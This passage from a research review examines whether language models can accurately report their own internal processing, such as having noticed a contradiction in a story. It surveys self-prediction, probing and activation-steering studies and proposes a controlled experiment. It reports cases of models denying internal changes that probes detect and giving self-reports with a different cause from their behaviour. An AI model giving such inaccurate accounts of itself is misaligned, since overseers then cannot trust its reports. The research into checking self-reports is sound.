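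Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves by internally computing the reply they would give and reading off its second letter. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access, but not that it would be second-order computation, because the letter comes from an ordinary first-order process.

A coherence rating is a single digit, and models in this study could often predict replies that short. They could not predict features of longer replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They were also no better than another model at predicting whether they would change an answer after a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. Missing a contradiction seems more like being swayed by a hint than like choosing a letter, so this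 result gives some reason to doubt that models know which contradictions they miss.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models without such training on a benchmark called Introspect-Bench. Among other tasks, models had to predict a particular word in their own reply, or identify which of five wordings of a question had produced a reply, without writing out any reasoning. On average, a model did better on questions about its own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021).

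The size of this advantage is unclear. The table of scores lists an average of 64.2% for "Self Introspection", lower than the figures for five of the ten named models, with no explanation of how the researchers calculated it. The other models also had no chance to learn from the target's past behaviour, whereas GPT-4o did in Binder and colleagues' experiment.

One task, relevant to reasoning models, asked models to predict, without reasoning, what they would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer than its immediate answers to the choices it made after reasoning. This might be foresight, but the request to predict may also have made the model consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues' analysis of a smaller model gives some support to the second explanation, since that model's attention spread more widely over the text when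 it was predicting.

### When a near-copy predicts just as well

A model might predict itself best only because no other model is as similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by using 21 open-weight models, including some that differed only in their random initialization.

Researchers gave language models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. They also asked each model which sentence was better. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities more closely than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

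The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities, but there was no extra benefit when the answers and probabilities came from the same model. Even then, the correlation between them never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, had the same result, as did an analysis of only the largest models.

A near-copy is a demanding comparison, because it leaves little room for a model to do better on itself. But of these studies, this one has the design closest to a test on contradictions. Researchers could measure how much less probable the cheeseburger becomes in the vegetarian version, ask the model whether that version contradicts itself, and compare the two results. A correlation wouldn't show that the model had used its own probabilities to answer, because other models' probabilities probably drop in the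 same stories. The model's answers would have to match its own drops more closely than those of other models.

### Reporting how one decides

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report why they choose as they do. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 imaginary shoppers. One shopper, Macbeth, was looking for a flat, and the weights he gave to qualities such as ceiling height were set at random. The training data contained 50 of each shopper's choices but never the weights.

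The researchers used new choices to estimate how much weight the models gave each quality, then asked the models to state those weights in separate conversations. The correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without this training, the correlations for the same models were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense doesn't explain the result. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 and also improved reports about choices the models had not been trained on.

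The models couldn't have inferred the weights from earlier choices in the conversation, because there were none. But they may have learned during training that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, and recalled this as a fact about Macbeth. Plunkett and colleagues say they don't know whether the models introspected. Because neither model learned the intended weights perfectly, a useful further test would be to check whether GPT-4o's reports match its own errors better than GPT-4o mini's errors. Knowledge of Macbeth alone couldn't explain such a difference.

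If this method were applied to ratings, it could show whether a model can state how many points it usually deducts for a contradiction. That would be knowledge of a lasting tendency, and it wouldn't tell us whether the model noticed the contradiction in Mary's story.

### Looking inward or looking at the story

How much of this counts as introspection depends partly on a philosophical dispute. Singh and colleagues have in mind a family of views on which self-knowledge comes from monitoring one's own mind. David Armstrong and William Lycan compared this monitoring to a sense, while David Rosenthal describes it as having thoughts about one's other mental states.

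Peter Carruthers argues instead that people work out their own thoughts much as they work out other people's, by interpreting the evidence. Alex Byrne holds that people find out what they believe by attending to the world. For example, they answer "Do I believe it is raining?" by looking out of the window.

More of a model's reports qualify on these views. If a reasoning model reads an objection in its own trace and concludes that it noticed the contradiction, it could gain self-knowledge of Carruthers' kind, even though its conclusion fails Lindsey's internality criterion. A model asked "Do you think this story contradicts itself?" can follow Byrne's procedure by examining the story. The answer would be about the model itself, but the model needn't inspect its activations to give it.

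Byrne's procedure could also explain why models predict their own behavior well. When two models assess the same story, each reaches a judgment that predicts its own rating better than the other model's rating. This is close to the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues describe.

Neither view makes "I noticed it at the cheeseburger" much easier to establish. A model can work out its present opinion by looking at the story, but not what happened when it first processed the sentence. It could try to infer that it noticed, but if it wrote nothing at the time, it has little evidence beyond the general assumption that it would have noticed. The dispute matters for reports of present opinions, but on any of these views, a report of past noticing needs some connection to the earlier processing.

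### A proposed test with stories

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) notes that whether models without special training have privileged access is still an open question, and suggests training a second model to predict the first one's reports. No published study appears to have done this for contradictions in stories, although what such a study would need already exists.

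Researchers would first have models A and B rate many paired stories and record which contradictions each one flagged. Then, in new conversations, each model would predict the ratings and misses of both models on stories left out of the record. Both would receive the same story and the same record of past ratings and flags. If $a_{XY}$ is the accuracy of model X when it predicts model Y, the average advantage of predicting oneself is

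$$\text{self-advantage} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_{AA} + a_{BB}) - (a_{AB} + a_{BA})\right]$$

This cancels out the benefit of simply being the better predictor. For Llama and GPT-4o in Binder and colleagues' experiment, it is about 15 percentage points.

The record is essential. Suppose that A gives every contradictory story a 3, B gives each one a 6, and both "predict" by stating their own rating. Without the record, each would always predict itself correctly and never the other, for a self-advantage of 100 points. With the record, B could work out that A always gives a 3, and the advantage would vanish.

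A model's predictions about itself should also be compared with a simple calculation from its record of past answers. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports how well 26 open models predicted their own accuracy on different kinds of questions about images. With a record of 15 marked answers per kind, their predictions were off by an average of 12.3 points. Taking the accuracy in the record as the prediction gave an average error of 8.7 points, and adjusting it towards other models' average reduced the error to 5.8. If a model's predictions are no more accurate than such a formula, they don't show that it has special knowledge of its weaknesses.

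It is harder to ask a model whether it would miss a contradiction than to ask what rating it would give. A model that overlooks the contradiction in a story has no reason to predict a miss, and if it does notice the contradiction, it will expect to notice it. Researchers therefore have to point out the contradiction and ask whether the model would have mentioned it if asked only for a rating. This spoils any attempt by the model to simulate itself, because it has already been told about the contradiction.

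Earlier results suggest that any advantage a model has in predicting its own misses would be small. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports no consistent advantage for untrained models predicting whether their own answers were correct. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), probes of other models' activations predicted a model's correctness on mathematics as well as probes of its own activations did. On factual questions, there was little difference for most models. Models may find the same questions hard, so the most informative stories would be those that A flags and B misses, or the reverse. The test should also include a near-copy of each model, as in the grammar experiment.

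Reasoning models would have to predict their own ratings without writing a trace, because otherwise they could rate the story in the trace and copy the number. Even without a trace, a clear self-advantage would support only reports like "I would rate this story 5". To support a report like "I noticed it at the cheeseburger", researchers would have to compare it with the model's activations at the sentence about the cheeseburger.

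## How can a self-report be checked against the model's internal states?

If a probe finds a sign of conflict at the cheeseburger sentence and the model reports noticing the contradiction there, the two may agree only because both depend on the story, which the model can still read when it answers.

To find out whether the report depends on the internal signal, researchers have to change the signal and keep the text the same. This takes three steps:

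1. Find a signal in the activations that tracks the inconsistency.
2. Strengthen, remove or replace it while the model processes exactly the same words.
3. See whether the report changes.

If the self-report changes with the internal signal while the story's wording stays the same, the story alone can't explain the change. Several teams published checks of this kind in 2026, but none used contradictory stories.

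### Why agreement with a probe is not enough

A probe may rely on information that the model barely uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B while the model judged factual statements after being told to answer incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations down into thousands of components called features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists.

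The researchers then removed features and counted how many answers switched between "True" and "False". Removing features that were on both lists switched 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe switched 6%, and removing random features switched 1%. But removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones, so someone relying on the probe alone would have misjudged which features mattered to the answers.

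*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about made-up ones. But when the researchers pushed the activations along it, the model refused fewer questions and fabricated more answers. The direction seems to have captured differences in how the prompts were built.

An accurate self-report can mislead in a similar way. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* calls it "causal bypass" when a report relies on something correlated with the state it describes rather than on the state itself. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B to report how active one of its own neurons was at a particular word. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's activity with another value, the reports mostly didn't change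 to match, except for neurons in early layers at words near the end of the prompt. The models had apparently learned to estimate the neuron's usual activity from the text. Training them on overwritten values as well fixed most of the problem.

A model could say "I noticed it at the cheeseburger" and be right without using any information about its internal states, because it could infer from the story where a competent reader would notice the contradiction. To count as evidence that the model is reporting an internal signal, its reports have to be accurate for ordinary stories and also change to match when researchers alter that signal. A model that passes only the second test may just be detecting that something abnormal has happened to it.

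### Comparing a real change with a sham

A model may report a change because it tends to say yes, so researchers include sham runs, in which they do everything except alter the activations. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked models whether anything in their computation had changed. Mistral 7B answered yes in 94.9% of the runs with altered activations, but also in 89.5% of the sham runs. Qwen2.5 7B answered no in every run of both kinds.

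A model may also react to any disturbance, whatever its content. Researchers test for this by adding a random change to the model's internal states. Phi-4 reported a change in 58% of runs with a random change but only 29.5% of runs with the targeted one, so its reports can't have depended on what the targeted change meant. Ferrara argues that the random change should match the targeted one in both size and effect on the model's output, since a random change of equal size usually does less damage. This matching worked well for only one of the models, Qwen2.5 7B.

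*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a successful comparison. Pushing activations along a direction learned from correct and incorrect answers had an effect of 9.1 percentage points. The effect was −0.8 points for a random direction and −0.3 points for a direction at right angles to the learned one. Neither of these two effects was distinguishable from zero.

Researchers also have to rule out that the model is reading its own output. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B off topic while it was answering a question, and the model sometimes corrected itself partway through. A control with pre-written text indicated that the model was largely responding to the words already in the reply rather than monitoring its internal states. Ferrara guards against this by giving the visible text to an unaltered copy of the model and seeing how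 well it can guess.

### Information that doesn't reach the report

Ferrara's study, published in August 2026, covers eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. The main test altered activations at layer 16 while the models processed ordinary benchmark questions. No model's reports distinguished altered runs from sham runs. In the largest set of trials, 11,216 pairs from two models, the AUC was 0.5007, practically the same as guessing. A broader test of three models used other kinds of alteration at several depths and had much the same result.

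The models' internal states did contain the information, though. A linear probe identified the altered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5 7B and 75% in Mistral 7B, each on 48 held-out examples. It made no errors at later layers. A copy of Qwen2.5 7B that Ferrara trained to report such changes was right in all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, so the test could have detected an ability to report them.

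The ordinary Qwen2.5 7B always denied that anything had changed, but its stated confidence in the denial averaged 0.62 in altered runs and 0.86 in sham runs. This confidence separated the two kinds of run with an AUC of 0.647. A test with stories should therefore follow "Did you notice?" with a question about the model's confidence in its answer.

Ferrara's results provide almost no evidence about reasoning models. The R1-distilled Qwen 14B often reached its 512-token limit before answering, and 79% to 88% of its replies were unusable, which left 12 complete pairs. Ferrara excluded Qwen3 14B because only 5 of its 384 replies could be counted.

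The layer also matters more than a single negative result suggests. In November, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published versions from many stages of its training. As the model read nine numbered sentences, the researchers altered its activations at one of them, and the model had to name that sentence. The alteration was four times the typical size of the activations. The researchers also used a probe to identify the altered sentence on the same trials. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

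| Version of OLMo 3 32B | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

So the information was easy to read long before the model could report it. But altering layer 6 of the released model instead of layer 0 reduced its accuracy from 89.6% to 37.7%. Ferrara's broader test began at layer 8, so it may have missed the layers where models report best, although it also used different models and alterations.

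Rubin and colleagues' probe reached 37.2% even in a network with random weights. The architecture alone can carry traces of an alteration forward to later tokens, and presumably traces of different words too. A probe used on paired stories therefore also needs to be tested on an untrained copy of the model. If it separates the two Marys there, it isn't detecting a contradiction.

### How a model turns a change into a report

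Researchers can look for the parts of a model that produce its reports of injected concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) traced them in Gemma 3 27B, which reported an injected thought in about 39% of trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one.

They found a two-stage mechanism. Features just after the injection, called "evidence carriers", each respond to certain kinds of disturbance. These carriers suppress later "gate" features, which push the model towards answering no. The model therefore denies an injection by default, and reports one when enough evidence suppresses the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their ordinary activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from injected runs into ordinary ones, the model reported thoughts that nobody had injected, in up to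 25.1% of trials.

Resetting the gates had less effect on whether the model could name the concept than on whether it detected one. When the researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a concept, the reset lowered the rate at which the model named it from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detecting a change and identifying it therefore depend on partly separate mechanisms.

How readily a model denies noticing anything also depends on its training. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that training teaches models to deny having thoughts. If so, a model may say "No, I didn't notice anything" because it has learned to talk about itself that way, even when the relevant signal is present.

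This account relies on transcoders, which are separately trained approximations of parts of the model, and on another language model to judge the replies. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used neither in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled tokens, or nowhere, and asked the model to give that token's label, or "none" if there was no injection. They scored the first token of the reply, so the model had none of its own text to read when it answered.

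| Model | Named the right token | Answered "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten tokens would be right 10% of the time. The figures are higher than they would be for concepts in general, because the researchers kept only the 300 that had worked best in earlier trials.

Zou and colleagues then copied the outputs of individual attention heads from one run into another. A set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether a model reported any position. One or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it named. In the most telling test, the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one token with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' token in 38% to 40%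 of trials and the gate heads' token in 3% to 5%. When the researchers set the gate heads to their uninjected state, the models reported fewer positions even if the router heads still supplied one.

Both studies show that some reports depend on specific internal events. But a model that detects an injection is detecting something abnormal, whereas reading a contradictory text is part of its normal work.

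### When deciding and reporting share a cause

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) did not use injections in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. In October, they extended the experiment on imaginary shoppers to Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning switched off. They trained the model to choose for 100 characters, then asked how heavily it had weighted each quality.

Here, too, the model could act on information well before it could report it. Partway through training, its choices matched the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). By a later stage, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report.

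The researchers then built 32 pairs of models, each trained on one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only the one built on the later stage reported accurately. For every model, they estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two profiles. The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but it depended most on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

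This fits the idea that accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the models' choices. But every accurate model came from the later stage and every inaccurate one from the earlier stage, so some of the difference may come from the longer training rather than accuracy. The two groups' scores also overlap too much to classify an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but have a different cause from its choices.

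They also ran the main model with its reasoning switched on, and its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, without the early collapse. This was only one run, but it suggests that results from models that answer directly may not carry over to models that write a trace first.

### What carries over to contradictions in a story

The controls in these studies can also be used to test whether a model notices contradictions in a story. The studies also give a reason to doubt a model's denials, since a model can deny a change that a probe easily detects. They don't show whether any model can report having noticed a contradiction, because they tested artificial changes or trained preferences rather than contradictions in a text the model read.

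A model that can report artificial changes may not be able to report natural signals. In the study of causal bypass, models trained on both used overlapping but different sets of attention heads for each.

The closest published work on contradictions is a small study from August, *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026). Lee gave 85 statements and questions based on 17 philosophical cases to Gemma 3 4B. One case described a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and its coherent counterpart was a square drawn inside a circle. A probe separated coherent items from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, compared with at most 0.54 for classifiers that used only length or wording. The model labelled 58 of the 85 items paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. Lee didn't test whether changing the signal the probe detected would change the model's judgements,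 and names this as the most informative next step.

### A design for paired stories

No published study appears to have combined the three steps for contradictions in stories, but the necessary controls exist. The design below assembles them.

Each story needs four versions. Mary can be a carefree eater, a strict vegetarian, a woman whom her friend Joan mistook for a vegetarian, or a carefree eater who finds a diamond ring in her salad, which is surprising but consistent. The last two are necessary because the existing probes barely separated the vegetarian's story from the one with Joan's mistake. Twenty-five stories would be far too few, because researchers would need nearly 400 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of stories flagged from 60% to 50%. They would need somewhat fewer if the same stories appeared in every condition.

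**Finding the signal.** Researchers train a probe at the end of the target sentence to separate the inconsistent version from the other three, keeping all versions of a story together when they divide the material. They train another probe to separate the surprising version from the ordinary consistent one. If *w* is the direction of the inconsistency probe and *s* the direction of the surprise probe, they can take out the part of *w* that lies along *s*:

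$$u \propto w - \frac{w \cdot s}{s \cdot s}\,s$$

The vector *u* is scaled to length 1. If *u* no longer separates the inconsistent stories from the others, the original probe was mostly detecting surprise and the experiment should stop there. Removing surprise from the probe may also discard part of the real signal, because contradictions are themselves surprising.

**Changing the signal.** Let *m* be the average of $u \cdot h$ in the consistent stories, where *h* is the list of activations. To remove the signal from the vegetarian's story, researchers replace *h* with

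$$h' = h + (m - u \cdot h)\,u$$

Suppose the signal, the component along *u*, averages 2 in consistent stories and is 5 in the story about the vegetarian's cheeseburger. The intervention resets it to 2 and leaves the components orthogonal to *u* unchanged. To strengthen the signal in a consistent story, researchers set it to the average for inconsistent stories. Both changes keep the signal within its natural range, so the model has less of an abnormality to detect than when researchers inject a vector four times the usual size.

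The change to the model's internal states should apply only while the model processes the target sentence. If it continued into the question, it could distort how the model processes the question itself. The comparison should also include sham runs, random changes with a similar effect on the output, and a separate change to the surprise signal. Asking an unrelated question, such as whether the story mentions a dog, would show whether the change makes the model more likely to answer yes in general.

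At a later token, the model can also undo the change by attending to both "vegetarian" and "cheeseburger" and computing the conflict again. Researchers should therefore train another probe on the activations just before the reply to check whether the signal has returned. If it has, an unchanged report doesn't show that the report is independent of the signal.

The model gives its rating, says whether the story contradicts itself, and says whether it noticed a contradiction while reading, each in a separate conversation. The table shows possible results of removing the signal from inconsistent stories, compared with sham runs.

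| Ratings | Flags | "I noticed" reports | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Fall | Fall | The signal contributes to judging the story, and the report may simply follow that judgement |
| Rise | No change | No change | The signal affects ratings, but the model finds the conflict again when the question points to it |
| No change | No change | Fall | The report depends on the earlier signal separately from the judgement of the story |
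| No change | No change | No change | The model doesn't use the signal, or it has restored it |
| Change | Change | Change, and as much with random directions | The replies react to disturbance in general |
| Any result | Any result | Fall as much when researchers remove only the surprise signal | The report follows general surprise, so it supports "something was odd" but not "I noticed a contradiction" |

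In the third result, the model would still recognise the contradiction when asked about the story, but would report that it hadn't noticed it while reading. This would be the best evidence that the model's report is about past noticing, though even this wouldn't establish second-order computation.

Asking the model where it noticed a contradiction would make the test harder to pass by rereading the story. Researchers could strengthen the signal at a harmless sentence, such as the one in which Mary sits down, and then ask at which sentence the model noticed a contradiction. If the model relies on the signal, it should sometimes pick that sentence instead of the one about the cheeseburger, which it would pick if it relied on the story. Researchers would also have to ask which sentence *is* contradictory, because strengthening the signal may make the harmless sentence seem contradictory. The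 result would suggest that the model is reporting on its own processing only if its answers about noticing shifted more than its answers about which sentence is contradictory.

Researchers should run every test on a reasoning model with reasoning off and again with it on, allowing enough tokens for the trace to finish. After removing the signal, they should also count how often the trace mentions the cheeseburger. The check can use only replies whose traces don't mention the conflict, because otherwise the model could base its report on the trace.
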